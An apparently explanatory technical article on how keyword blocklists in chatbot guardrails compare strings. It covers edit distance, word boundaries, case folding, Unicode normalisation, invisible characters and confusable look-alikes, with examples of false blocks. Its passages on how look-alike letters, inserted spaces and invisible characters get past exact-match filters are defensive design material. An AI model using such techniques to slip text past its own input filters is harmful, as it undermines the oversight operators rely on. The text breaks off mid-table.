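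| car park | carpark | 1 | Delete the space |
| café | CAFE | 4 | Replace all four characters |
| Saint Helena | St. Helena | 4 | Delete "a", "i" and "n", insert a period |
| 1776 | seventeen seventy-six | 21 | Replace four characters, insert 17 |

BanList, an open-source filter from Guardrails AI (2024), accepts a distance of up to 1 unless the operator changes the limit. On the example list it would catch "carpark" and miss the other three variants. (If it also ignored case, "CAFE" would be only one edit away, but the documentation doesn't settle that.)

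In the documentation's example, the banned words are "codename" and "athena", and the filter stops a message containing "the code name A T H E N A". Because "code name" is one edit from "codename", that match is enough to stop the message, so the example doesn't show that BanList can find a word with spaces between its letters.

Raising the limit is not a workable way to catch the other variants. At a limit of 4, the filter would match "St. Helena", but as the rule is defined, it would also block every message, because four deletions turn "café" into an empty string, which every message contains. Even a limit of 1 produces false matches for short entries. For example, 36 other four-digit strings are one edit away from "1776", including "1976" and "1779". Guardrails AI's own example, "athena", is one edit away from "athens", typed without a capital.

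Edit distance catches typos well, since most involve only a character or two. But it measures how much of a string has changed, regardless of meaning, so 1776 is much closer to 1976 than to "seventeen seventy-six".

"Within one edit" also isn't an equivalence relation, because it isn't transitive. "Park" is one edit from "bark", and "bark" is one edit from "bard", but "park" is two edits from "bard". The relation is reflexive, because a string is zero edits from itself, and symmetric, because any edit can be undone with another edit.

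Therefore, no folding can reproduce the one-edit rule. Suppose a function *k* gave two strings the same representative exactly when they were within one edit. Then *k*(park) = *k*(bark) and *k*(bark) = *k*(bard), so *k*(park) = *k*(bard), and the filter would have to treat "park" and "bard" as the same even though they are two edits apart. Letting *k* join a few extra pairs would not help. Any string can become any other one edit at a time, so a folding that joins every one-edit pair joins all strings, and a filter that used it would block every message.

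For this reason a program can't prepare for fuzzy matching by folding the list once and then searching for exact matches. It can search inside a message by changing the grid slightly to let a match begin anywhere. But with 10,000 entries of ten characters each and a message of 2,000 characters, it must fill in 200 million cells, compared with at most 4,000 moves for Aho–Corasick. Programmers have found shortcuts that work well when the limit is small, and a filter can also combine methods. One blocklist program on Hugging Face, written for a video generator, converts the prompt to lowercase and reduces repeated spaces to one. It then looks for whole words and, for longer words, also accepts partial matches within a limited difference in characters.

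### Which differences each filter ignores

In the table below, "yes" and "no" are answers found in the filter's documentation, either directly or through a stated rule. "Pattern" means that the operator can cover the difference with a regular expression. "Not documented" means that the documentation doesn't give an answer, so it could be either. The columns for abbreviations and numbers refer to the pairs on the example list.

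| Filter | Case | Accents | Spaces | Punctuation | Abbreviations | Numbers | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, word filter | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Bedrock, regular expressions | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern |
| Azure, exact match | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
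| Azure, regular expressions | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern |
| Gemini Enterprise | Not documented | Yes, optional | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| BanList, default limit | Yes, one edit | Yes, one edit | Yes, one edit | Yes, one edit | No | No | Yes, one edit |
| LLM Guard | Yes, optional | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
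| NeMo Guardrails | Yes, optional | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern | Pattern |

AWS, Microsoft and Google answer only one of 21 questions about their plain word lists, which is whether Gemini Enterprise can ignore accents. A company may write "exact match" and still ignore case, so the ordinary meanings of "exact match" and "substring" don't justify answering "no" to the other 20.

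None of the makers in the table documents a built-in rule for abbreviations or spelled-out numbers, so an operator who wants to catch "St. Helena" should assume they must write the variant or pattern themselves. The manuals don't establish that most deployed filters are strict, meaning that they compare strings code point by code point. Some aren't, since TrueFoundry's filter and the one in *Denied words* ignore case by default.

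An operator can fill in most of the open cells in a few minutes by putting harmless words on a list and sending the variants as messages. Microsoft recommends waiting about five minutes before testing a new term, so that it has time to take effect.

### Why operators still keep lists

Operators still use blocklists despite these gaps, even though the same companies sell trained classifiers, partly because many lists have nothing to do with dangerous content. Guardrails AI recommends BanList for keeping internal code names from leaking, and no general classifier could recognize "Athena" as the secret name of next year's product. *Custom Blocklists with Azure Content Safety*, a tutorial, suggests blocking brand names and demonstrates the method with a list of Gen Alpha slang. People who mention a competitor usually aren't trying to hide it, so a filter that handles variations in capitalization,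 spacing and common abbreviations would meet most of these operators' needs.

Lists are also quick and predictable. Azure AI Content Safety lets the operator end the analysis as soon as a listed term matches, without running the classifiers. NeMo Guardrails returns the patterns that matched, so an operator who gets a complaint about a blocked message can find and change the entry responsible.

Chatbot providers in China are also under official pressure to keep keyword lists. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, covers chatbots in use as well as training data. Its main text, as translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that providers "shall" use keywords, classification models and other means to check what users type. For models that run on a user's own device, providers must check the output with technologies such as keyword libraries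 and update those libraries regularly.

An appendix requires a library of at least 10,000 keywords, enough to fill an entire Bedrock word list, with updates at least once a week. The library must cover 17 kinds of risk, with at least 200 keywords for each of eight political and criminal categories, such as separatism and terrorism, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider can decide how to distribute the other 7,500.

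This may not be a legal duty, despite the word "shall". "GB/T" marks a standard as recommended rather than mandatory ("GB"), and a May 2026 compliance guide from Tech Jacks Solutions lists this one as recommended. The appendix has even less force than the main text. The contents page of the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), labels it as informative.

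The figure of 10,000 was already only advice in the standard's predecessor, which was published in February 2024 and also translated by CSET. Under that document, a library "should" reach the total, but a provider that missed a "should" could still pass the overall assessment. Officials use the current standard in filing and registering services that can influence public opinion, so the provider of a public chatbot still has a strong reason to follow it. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release new models.

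The standard can also make false blocks more harmful. Providers must announce and apply a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The 2024 document set the threshold at three times in a row or five in a day, while the current one leaves the number to the provider. If a provider counted keyword matches without checking them, a user could lose access by rephrasing an innocent question a few times.

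The appendix sets a target for the number of keywords but gives no rule for comparing strings. A strict filter needs more keywords than a lenient one to catch the same messages. At 256 variants for a phrase like "car park", a provider could reach 10,000 entries in English with 40 such phrases. If the provider folded the variants, the filter would catch the same messages, but the library would have only 40 entries, far short of the target.

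## Spaces, punctuation and invisible characters

Converting everything to lowercase reduces the 256 variants of "car park" to two, one with the space and one without. The space is harder to deal with than case because programs also use it to find where words begin and end. Suppose a filter already ignores case, and the only remaining choice is how it should treat spaces and punctuation.

Substring matching looks for the listed characters anywhere in a message, so it finds "car park" in "The man with the scar parked outside." Whole-word matching rejects that match because it starts partway through "scar" and ends partway through "parked". But it also rejects "Where are the car parks?", which the operator probably wanted to catch. Neither method finds "carpark", because it has no space.

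### How a program finds the edges of a word

The Unicode Consortium defines whole-word search in its annex on text segmentation, a standard for dividing text into characters, words and sentences. The text must contain the keyword's characters in order, with a word boundary on each side, so whole-word matching never finds anything that substring matching would miss.

To find the boundaries, a program examines each pair of neighboring characters and goes down a list of rules until one applies. In simplified form, the main rules for English are:

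1. Put no boundary between two letters, two digits, or a letter and a digit.
2. Put no boundary beside a period or apostrophe that has a letter on each side, or beside a period or comma that has a digit on each side.
3. Put no boundary between an underscore and a letter or digit.
4. Put a boundary everywhere else.

| Text | Pieces under the default rules |
|---|---|
| car park | "car", space, "park" |
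| car-park | "car", hyphen, "park" |
| car.park | One piece |
| car_park | One piece |
| can't | One piece |
| Se7en | One piece |

A hyphen counts as a word boundary because people expect a search for "Italian" to find "Italian-American". The Unicode Consortium accepts that this also splits "re-sort", which is a single word.

The rule for periods works well for "example.com" but badly when someone forgets the space after a sentence. In "I'm in the car park.Where are you?", it treats "park.Where" as one word, so a whole-word search for "car park" fails. Apostrophes cause a similar problem in French. "L'école" (the school) is one word under the default rules, so a filter that lists "école" misses it. For French and Italian, the Unicode Consortium (2026) suggests an extra rule that puts a boundary between an apostrophe and a vowel.

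Many programs use a cruder test, the regular-expression symbol `\b`, which treats letters, digits and underscores as parts of words and everything else as a gap. It finds "école" in "l'école" and "car park" before the missing space, but it also finds "can" in "can't". The "word boundary" option in Gemini Enterprise could follow either rule, because Google Cloud's example, "Hello world" against "Helloworld", gives the same result under both.

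### The Scunthorpe problem

Programmers call a false block of this kind the Scunthorpe problem, after a town in England. *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016) traces it to 1996, when the internet provider AOL entered the British market. Residents of Scunthorpe couldn't register because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. AOL's support staff told one resident to spell the name with an "o" instead of the "u". A spokeswoman said AOL had "renamed the town in order not to cause offense" while its technicians worked on removing the block.

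In a letter in *RISKS DIGEST 18.08* (1996), an issue of a mailing list about computer hazards, Flavian Wallis pointed out that the new spelling replaced an English obscenity with its French equivalent. Another reader noted that the first two letters of "America" mean the same thing in Turkish. A substring filter that covered many languages would wrongly flag many names.

The same mistake kept the name of Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, out of Twitter's trending topics in May 2020. He had dominated the political news for almost a week, but Twitter's anti-pornography filter matched part of his surname. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* (2020) quotes a report in the *Guardian* that misspellings such as "#cummnings" trended instead. Twitter suggested them to users who tried to type the correct hashtag. The filter looked for an exact spelling, even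 inside longer words, so it blocked the real name and let the misspellings through.

In 2004 Google's SafeSearch, an optional filter for search results, hid the website of the Sussex Archaeological Society because "Sussex" ends in "sex". Smith recounts that Matt Cutts, a Google engineer, defended such errors by arguing that people who switch SafeSearch on mostly accept a cautious filter. The argument is weaker for a public chatbot, whose users didn't choose its blocklist and usually can't see it.

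Substring matches can also arise by chance. When a reader suggested that AOL's customers encrypt their email, Peter Miller replied in The Risks Digest (1996) that encrypted text could itself contain the forbidden letters. Encryption programs often write their output with 64 characters (the capitals, the small letters, the digits and two symbols). If the filter ignores case, the chance that a particular four-letter word begins at any given position is (2/64)⁴, or about one in a million. A text of 2,000 characters has 1,997 possible starting positions, so about one such text in 525 contains the word. With 100 four-letter words on the list, about one text in six would contain at least one. Programmers who paste keys or encoded files into a chatbot could trigger such matches. Whole-word matching makes them roughly a thousand times rarer, since one of the two symbols has to appear on each side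 of the word.

Whole-word matching would have spared Scunthorpe, Sussex and Cummings, but it can't help when innocent text contains the entire listed word. In 2025, US Defense Department officials were removing material about diversity from the department's websites. *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, 2025) reports that officials marked some photos for deletion seemingly just because of the word "gay". These included pictures of the *Enola Gay*, the plane that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and of an engineer surnamed Gay.

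In January 2025, the bank Virgin Money's chatbot made the same kind of mistake, according to Fortune (2025). When a customer used the bank's name in a question about merging two accounts, the chatbot replied, "Please don't use words like that", apparently referring to "virgin". The bank apologized. An exception for its own name could have prevented this, but an operator has to think of each such exception in advance.

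### Three ways to deal with the missing space

An operator who wants the keyword "car park" to catch "carpark" can delete all spaces and punctuation, make the space optional, or list the variants.

Deleting dividers such as spaces and hyphens from both the keyword list and the message catches the most variants. This turns "car park", "car-park" and even "c a r p a r k" into "carpark". Collation's shifted treatment, which moves spaces and punctuation to the fourth level, makes the same strings equal at strengths 1 to 3. People often want this for names, and Whistler and Scherer show it placing "di Silva" next to "diSilva".

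But deleting spaces and punctuation also makes "car pet" equal to "carpet" and "now here" equal to "nowhere". The entry "1776" on the example list would block questions about "buses 17, 76 and 90" and a price of £17.76. At least one forum seems to have used such a filter. A commenter on Language Log remembered a post in which Rembrandt's *The Night Watch* had become "The Nigh\*\*\*\*ch". The filter had evidently ignored the space and matched a rude word formed by the last letter of "Night" and the first three of "Watch".

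A program can avoid some of these errors by recording where each character stood in the original message and accepting a match only if it begins and ends at a word boundary. The filter then no longer flags *The Night Watch* or "scar parked", but it still flags "17, 76", because that match begins and ends at word boundaries. It also misses "car parks", which plain deletion would have caught.

The optional space is more selective. Wherever an entry has a space, the message may have any run of dividers or none. "Car park" then matches "car-park" and "carpark", but "1776" doesn't match "17, 76" because the entry contains no space.

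This rule isn't an equivalence relation, because it isn't symmetric. The entry "car pet" matches "carpet" in a message, but the entry "carpet" doesn't match "car pet". Making the rule symmetric and transitive would defeat its purpose by turning it into the deletion rule. "Car pet" and "carp et" would both match "carpet", and so would match each other. In general, every string would match its form without dividers, and so would match every other string with the same letters and digits in the same order. Folding therefore can't reproduce the optional space, just as it can't reproduce the one-edit rule.

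The program can catch both spellings by replacing each run of dividers in the message with one space, then searching for both "car park" and "carpark". A phrase of *n* words has *n* − 1 gaps, each of which can be a space or nothing, so it needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ entries, or only four for a phrase of three words. Software can generate these entries and search for them all in one pass.

The optional space causes fewer false blocks than deletion, but it still causes some. If a company lists "White House" to keep its chatbot from discussing politics, the filter will also block the surname Whitehouse. A run of dividers can also include the end of a sentence, so the entry "car park" would match "We left the car. Park rangers came." The operator can fix the first problem by making the space compulsory in that entry, and the second by counting only spaces and hyphens as dividers.

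When an operator lists the variants by hand, the filter treats only those variants as equivalent. LLM Guard's sample list, for example, includes both "ZacksTrade" and "Zacks Trade". Operators who can't change how a vendor's filter compares strings often have no other option except regular expressions. A three-word phrase needs nine entries if each gap can be a space, a hyphen or nothing.

The table compares the three methods on the example list, assuming that the first method searches anywhere in the message, that each of the other two matches only whole words, and that the operator has listed all three forms of each gap.

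| Text in the message | Harmless? | Delete dividers | Optional space | List variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpark, car-park | No | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| car park, with two spaces | No | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| c a r p a r k | No | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| car parks | No | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| St. Helena | No | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| the car. Park rangers came | Yes | Blocked | Blocked | Passed |
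| the scar parked outside | Yes | Blocked | Passed | Passed |
| buses 17, 76 and 90 | Yes | Blocked | Passed | Passed |

For most lists, the optional space, limited to spaces and hyphens, looks like the best choice. Ordinary users write "carpark" and "car-park", and the operator can add plurals as separate entries. Deletion makes more sense for a short list of long, distinctive phrases such as "Saint Helena", which is unlikely to appear by accident when a program runs other words together.

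### Characters that leave no mark

Unicode has 17 space characters, including the no-break space (code point 160), which keeps "10 km" on one line. It looks like an ordinary space (code point 32), but an exact match treats the two as different. Unicode also has characters that are normally invisible.

| Character | Code point | Usual purpose | Default word boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft hyphen | 173 | Shows where a word may split at the end of a line | None |
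| Zero-width space | 8203 | Allows a line break without a visible gap | On both sides |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 8204 | Keeps neighboring letters from joining | None |
| Zero-width joiner | 8205 | Makes neighboring characters join | None |

These characters often get into messages by accident. Web publishers put soft hyphens into long words, for example, and someone who copies a paragraph into a chatbot copies the hyphens too. If "carpark" has a soft hyphen after "car", its fourth character is the soft hyphen (code 173) instead of "p" (code 112), so an exact match for "carpark" fails even though the word looks normal.

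Collation ignores spaces and punctuation only under some settings, but it gives format characters, including all four in the table, weights of zero under every setting. Whistler and Scherer give the example of "role" with a format character in the middle, which differs from plain "role" only at the optional "identical" level. A filter that compared sort keys at any of the ordinary strengths would find the word.

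A keyword filter can find word boundaries correctly and still miss a keyword. Under the default rules, a soft hyphen doesn't split a word, so the filter correctly treats "carpark" with a soft hyphen inside it as one word. But an exact comparison includes the soft hyphen, so the word doesn't match "carpark" without one.

Deleting all invisible characters would remove some that carry meaning. In Persian, "a letter" (the kind sent by post) and "the names of" can have the same letters in the same order, with only a zero-width non-joiner to distinguish them. Several Indic scripts use this character and the zero-width joiner to control how consonants combine. The usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner, and without it the first syllable looks wrong.

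Emoji depend on the joiner too. The female firefighter emoji is a sequence of three characters: a woman, a zero-width joiner and a fire engine. If a program deletes the joiner, the reader sees a woman next to a fire engine. Even with the joiner in place, a filter that blocks the fire engine by substring search also blocks the firefighter. Whole-word matching avoids this because the Unicode rules put no word boundary inside such a sequence.

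A filter can delete invisible characters from a copy used only for comparison and send the original message to the model, so that Persian text arrives intact. Some false blocks remain, because an entry for the Persian for "the names of" would still match "a letter". Collation has the same weakness, since it also ignores the non-joiner. An operator with many Persian users could keep the non-joiner in the copy and remove only the soft hyphen and other characters that don't affect meaning.

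### Languages without spaces

Chinese, Japanese and Thai writers don't normally put spaces between words. The Unicode Consortium warns that finding word boundaries reliably in these languages takes a dictionary or some other special method. Without one, what counts as a "whole word" depends on which crude rule the program uses, and the two common rules fail in opposite ways.

Unicode's default rules put a word boundary on each side of every Chinese character, so whole-word matching finds the same matches as substring matching, including the false ones. The Japanese name for the Tokyo metropolis, 東京都, contains 京都 (Kyoto), so a filter that lists 京都 would also block questions containing 東京都.

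In Python, the word-boundary marker `\b` treats Chinese characters as ordinary letters and finds no boundary between them. A whole-word search for 京都 succeeds only if the name has a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the message on each side. In a normal Japanese sentence, the name has other Japanese characters next to it, so the filter misses it almost every time. An operator who tested the entry by sending only the name would see it work.

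Japanese uses a separate script, katakana, mainly for foreign words, and Unicode's default rules treat a run of katakana as one word. This prevents パン (bread) from matching パンダ (panda), but also from matching メロンパン (melon bread).

The better solution is a segmenter, a program that divides text into words. A simple one starts at the left and repeatedly takes the longest word in its dictionary that matches. The Chinese phrase 研究生命起源, "to research the origin of life", should be divided into 研究 (research), 生命 (life) and 起源 (origin). The simple segmenter instead begins with 研究生 (graduate student), because that is longer than 研究, and leaves 命 on its own. A filter with "graduate student" on its list would then block a question about biology. Starting from the right works for this phrase, but not for every phrase. Better segmenters choose the division that is most likely overall.

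Sometimes even a perfect dictionary can't determine where one word ends and the next begins. The Thai string ตากลม can be ตา กลม, "round eyes", or ตาก ลม, "exposed to the wind". Only the rest of the sentence shows whether the word for "eye" is there.

Korean uses spaces, but it attaches grammatical endings to the words before them. In the Unicode Consortium's example, "I live in Chicago", the Korean ending for "in" directly follows "Chicago" in Latin letters. The default word-boundary rules don't add a boundary where the alphabet changes, so a whole-word search for "Chicago" fails. A program can easily add one there, but if the name is also in Korean letters, the program needs a dictionary to separate the name from the ending.

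Dictionaries also go out of date, and the words that operators want to block are often new names or slang. If a segmenter doesn't know a word, it may split it or attach part of it to a neighbor, and whole-word matching will miss it. This matters in China because of the weekly keyword updates in the national standard's appendix. A provider that matches whole words would have to add the new keywords to the segmenter's dictionary too. A provider that matches substrings can skip that step but has to accept false matches like the one between Tokyo and Kyoto.

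## Letter case, accents and look-alike characters

The three methods for the missing space all started from a filter that already ignores case. For English, a programmer can build such a filter in one step by converting the keyword list and the message to lowercase. In German, Greek and Turkish, this step doesn't remove every case difference, so a filter described in its manual as ignoring case may still miss words that differ from the listed ones only in case.

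### Lowercasing is not case folding

The Unicode Consortium defines case folding, which prepares text for programs to compare, as a separate operation from lowercasing, which is meant for text that people read. For most letters the two give the same result, so both turn "CAR PARK" into "car park".

To derive the foldings, the Unicode Consortium starts with one character and collects every character that capitalizing or lowercasing can turn it into, or that can turn into it. It does the same for each character it has collected, until nothing new turns up. The result is an equivalence class, and one member, usually a small letter, represents the rest. (Cherokee is an exception. Its capitals entered Unicode first, so folding turns small Cherokee letters into capitals.)

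The German "ß" shows why lowercasing isn't enough for a filter. Germans usually write "Straße" (street) in capitals as "STRASSE". Lowercasing turns that into "strasse", which doesn't match "straße" on the filter's list. Full case folding replaces every "ß" with "ss", so both spellings become "strasse". Simple case folding only replaces one code point with another, so it leaves "ß" unchanged and misses "STRASSE". But it keeps every character in its place, which helps a filter that masks words.

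Greek has one capital sigma, "Σ" (931), but two small ones: "ς" (962) at the end of a word and "σ" (963) elsewhere. To lowercase "ΦΩΣ" (light) correctly as "φως", a program has to check whether the sigma ends the word. A program that converts each letter separately writes "φωσ", which doesn't match "φως" on the list. The check can also fail, because the rule skips over a period when it looks for the next letter. If someone forgets a space and writes "ΦΩΣ.Νερό" ("Light.Water"), the program treats the sigma as part of a longer word. Folding avoids this problem by using "σ" everywhere, but the sigma then no longer marks the end of a word, so under substring matching the folded entry "φωσ" also matches the beginning of "φωσφόρος" (phosphorus).

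Turkish treats dotted and dotless i as separate letters. The Unicode Consortium's *tr_Lower.txt*, a data file for Turkish, pairs "I" with "ı" and "İ" with "i". Default case folding pairs "I" with "i", as English does, so "ILIK", the Turkish for "lukewarm" in capitals, becomes "ilik", which means "bone marrow". A filter that uses default folding therefore misses "ILIK" if it lists "ılık" and blocks it by mistake if it lists "ilik".

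Unicode has an optional Turkish folding, but it turns "SAINT HELENA" into "saınt helena", which no longer matches the example list. The Unicode Consortium points out that programs often have no information about a text's language, and so no basis for choosing a folding. The choice can go unnoticed. Java, for instance, lowercases by the computer's language setting unless the programmer specifies otherwise, so a filter that works in London may fail on a server in Ankara.

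The table shows what three kinds of "case-insensitive" filter would find if each searches anywhere in the message and converts the keyword list and the message in the same way. The lowercasing column assumes the version that checks a sigma's position in the word.

| Entry | In the message | Lowercasing | Simple folding | Full folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straße | STRASSE | Miss | Miss | Match |
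| φως | ΦΩΣ | Match | Match | Match |
| φως | ΦΩΣ.Νερό | Miss | Match | Match |
| ılık | ILIK | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| İzmir | izmir | Miss | Miss | Miss |

The last row fails because folding splits "İ" into an "i" and a combining dot (code point 775), while the "i" in "izmir" has no separate dot.

Many programmers lowercase text simply because the command is available. According to *casing and collation*, a guide for programmers, Python has a separate command for case folding, while JavaScript has none. Lowercasing works almost as well as folding for an English keyword list, but full folding is clearly better for a German list and still isn't enough for a Turkish one. A Turkish collation at strength 2 would work because it ignores case by Turkish rules.

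### The four normalisation forms

An accented letter can be stored as one code point or as a letter plus a combining accent, and case folding doesn't remove this difference. If the list has "café" stored the first way and a message has "CAFÉ" stored the second way, the folded strings still don't match.

The Unicode Consortium warns in its core specification of cases in which a "security watchdog" screens for prohibited text but misses an alternative form of it, which a later program then treats as the prohibited text. In a chatbot, the later program is the language model.

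Normalisation removes such differences by rewriting equivalent sequences in one standard way. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes four versions, whose names use D for "decomposition", C for "composition" and K for "compatibility", because C was already in use.

| Form | What it does | "é" (233) becomes | "ﬁ" (64257) becomes | Cyrillic "а" (1072) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
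| NFD | Splits letters from their accents | 101, 769 | 64257 | 1072 |
| NFC | Splits them, then joins them again where it can | 233 | 64257 | 1072 |
| NFKD | As NFD, and replaces variant forms with plain characters | 101, 769 | 102, 105 | 1072 |
| NFKC | As NFC, and replaces variant forms with plain characters | 233 | 102, 105 | 1072 |

A filter can use either a C form or a D form with little effect on matching, provided that it applies the same one to the list and the message. Using a K form has a big effect, because NFKC and NFKD make compatibility equivalents identical as well as the canonically equivalent strings that NFC and NFD cover. Compatibility equivalents stand for the same underlying character but may look different.

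The ligature "ﬁ" in the table is a compatibility equivalent of "f" followed by "i". Text copied from a PDF sometimes contains it, so a filter that doesn't apply a K form can miss "find" in a pasted paragraph. The K forms also convert the full-width letters in Chinese and Japanese text ("ｃａｒ") to ordinary ones. They do the same for Unicode's bold and script mathematical alphabets, which some people use as decoration online, and they convert the no-break space to an ordinary space.

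The Unicode Consortium warns against applying the K forms blindly to arbitrary text, because they can remove distinctions that carry meaning. For example, NFKC turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so a student's question about the last digit of 17⁷⁶ becomes a question about "1776", which is on the example list. Moe and Roald (2026), in *Stringalign*, a tool for checking automatic transcriptions, consider NFC the likely choice for most research because it keeps text compact without changing how it looks. A filter can use the K forms more freely if it changes only a copy for comparison, as with invisible characters.

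Normalisation alone would catch none of the four variants on the example list. Microsoft's *Using Unicode Normalization to Represent Strings* explains that all four Unicode normalisation forms preserve case. None of the forms removes spaces or accents either.

They also keep the Cyrillic "а" distinct from the Latin "a". A similar pair shows why Unicode separates such letters. The Latin "B" and the Greek "Β" look the same, but their lowercase forms are "b" and "β". If both capitals had the same code point, a program couldn't tell which lowercase letter to write.

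### What accent removal costs

To remove accents, a program converts the text to NFD and deletes the combining marks. The word "café" becomes "cafe" plus an accent, and then "cafe". Most English readers take the two spellings for the same word, so this is an easy improvement to an English list. Together with case folding, it lets the entry "café" match "CAFE". Google's programming reference describes an option to ignore accents, and any collation at strength 1 ignores them too.

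In many other languages an accent separates different words:

- In German, "schon" means "already" and "schön" means "beautiful".
- In French, "côte" means "coast" and "côté" means "side".

"Schon" is one of the most common words in German, so if a company put a rival named Schön on its blocklist, a filter that strips accents would block a large share of its German customers' messages. Whistler and Scherer list four French words that differ only in their accents: "cote", "coté", "côte" and "côté". In Spanish, "año" (year) without its tilde is "ano" (anus), which some operators would want to block. If their filters strip accents, they would also reject "feliz año nuevo" (happy new year).

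Deleting combining marks can do more damage outside the Latin alphabet, where Unicode uses them for more than accents. NFD splits the Japanese "ぎ" (gi) into "き" (ki) and a voicing mark. Deleting the mark turns かぎ (key) into かき (persimmon). In Hindi, some vowels are combining marks, so deleting them turns कुल (total) into कल (yesterday or tomorrow). A programmer can prevent this by deleting only marks that follow a Latin letter.

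Accent removal also misses some letters that look accented. Unicode doesn't split "ø" into an "o" and a stroke, or "ł" into an "l" and a stroke, so the Polish city of Łódź becomes "Łodz" and doesn't match "Lodz". The default collation table sorts "ø" as an accented "o", as do most languages with a Latin alphabet, but a program that only deletes marks needs a separate rule for each such letter.

An operator whose customers write only in English could reasonably strip accents from everything. For a multilingual list, deciding whether to ignore accents entry by entry makes more sense. One way to do this is asymmetric search, in which an accented letter in an entry matches only the same accented letter in the text.

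### Look-alikes and the skeleton procedure

On a standard Russian keyboard, the letter "с" is on the same key as the Latin "c". A bilingual typist who switches layouts too late can therefore write "café" with a Cyrillic first letter and not notice. Case folding, normalisation and accent removal do not make this word match the entry "café".

The Unicode Consortium has a separate table for such confusables, characters that look alike but have different code points. The table maps about 6,565 characters to their look-alikes, according to the programmer paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Unicode 18.0, which the Unicode Consortium (2026) released in September, has 172,808 characters in total.

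The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2026) explains how to use the table. A program turns each string into a "skeleton", and two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. Suppose the message contains "café" with a Cyrillic "с" (1089) and a soft hyphen (173) left over from a web page.

| Step | Code points |
|---|---|
| Word in the message | 1089, 97, 173, 102, 233 |
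| 1. Convert the word to NFD | 1089, 97, 173, 102, 101, 769 |
| 2. Delete characters that are normally invisible | 1089, 97, 102, 101, 769 |
| 3. Replace each character with its prototype from the table | 99, 97, 102, 101, 769 |
| 4. Convert the result to NFD again | 99, 97, 102, 101, 769 |

A prototype is the character, or short sequence of characters, that represents a group of look-alikes. The prototype of the Cyrillic "с" is the Latin "c" (99). The fourth step changes nothing here, but it is necessary when a replacement contains a letter with an accent attached. The all-Latin "café" on the list has the same skeleton as the version with the Cyrillic "с", so the filter finds a match. For text in right-to-left scripts such as Hebrew, the program first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen.

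The skeleton is another folding function, so "has the same skeleton" is an equivalence relation. Visual similarity, like the one-edit rule, is not transitive, but the Unicode Consortium forces the data to be transitive and accepts that the test is sometimes too inclusive. For example, the table joins the dotted "i" to the Turkish "ı" because the two look the same with an acute accent. The Consortium considered measuring how close two characters look, which would be more precise but would take far more computing and better data.

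### Made for names, not for sentences

The Consortium designed the procedure for identifiers, such as domain names and usernames, which each refer to at most one thing. Its examples include "paypal" with two Cyrillic letters and the word "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic. A company that registers domain names can compare a new name with the existing ones and ask the applicant for an explanation if two skeletons match, which the Consortium calls a "soft no". After a false alarm, the applicant has to appeal, but most people register few names.

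A chatbot's filter checks every word of every message, so even unlikely false matches become frequent. The table's prototype for "m" is "r" followed by "n", because "rn" looks like "m" in small type. "Modem" and "modern" therefore have the same skeleton, "rnodern". Treating the two words as equal is sensible in domain names, where a fraudster could easily substitute one for the other, but in running text an entry for "modem" also blocks every use of "modern".

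Accidental matches between alphabets are harder to foresee. The Russian "гора" (mountain) has the same skeleton as the Spanish "ropa" (clothes), so a Spanish blocklist entry can block a Russian question about climbing. The Unicode Consortium warns that even among identifiers, checking for names that have look-alikes in another alphabet is likely to flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings.

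Skeletons are also useless as text. The Consortium says that they should "definitely not" serve as a normalisation. If a filter converts the message but not the keyword list, "modem" in the message becomes "rnodern" and no longer matches the entry "modem". A filter has to convert both and discard the skeletons after the comparison.

The confusables table also conflicts with NFKC on 31 characters, by paultendo's count. For example, the long "ſ" in old books is a form of "s", and NFKC treats it as one, but the table maps it to "f", which it resembles. A filter that used only the table would turn "Congreſs" into "Congrefs".

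The data may also omit look-alikes that matter to a keyword filter. In the 2025 edition of the standard, the Unicode Consortium said that collecting data on "gatekeeper-confusable" strings, roughly text that people can read but a checking program such as a spam filter doesn't recognize, was not currently a goal. The 2026 edition no longer has that sentence, but the data is still meant primarily to cover characters allowed in identifiers. Volunteers and font comparisons supplied the candidate pairs, and the Consortium removed those that always looked different at common sizes. It doesn't guarantee that the mappings will stay the same between versions, so an operator who stores skeletons has to recompute them after each update. For characters already defined in Unicode, case folding has been stable since version 5.0 and normalisation since version 4.1.

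Look-alike characters in a message aren't good evidence of bad intent. In *Data interference*, a study of software for analyzing collections of text, Di Cristofaro (2025) describes them as widespread on social media, where people and brands use lettering styles to help build an identity. Di Cristofaro tested three programs on the sentence "No matter what, love is love!" after adding emoji and writing "love" in look-alike characters. A human reader would count eight items, but one program counted nine and the other two counted 13, so unusual characters can also interfere with whole-word matching.

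### Where collation stops

Collation gives each alphabet its own weights, so it treats look-alikes as different even when they have the same skeleton. Whistler and Scherer's algorithm lets the user change the order of the alphabets, for instance to put Greek first in an index, but no order makes the Cyrillic "с" equal to the Latin "c".

The table compares the methods on seven pairs. "Yes" means that the method treats the two strings as the same.

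| Pair | Same word to a reader? | Full folding | NFKC | Accent removal | Skeleton | Collation, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| café, CAFÉ | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
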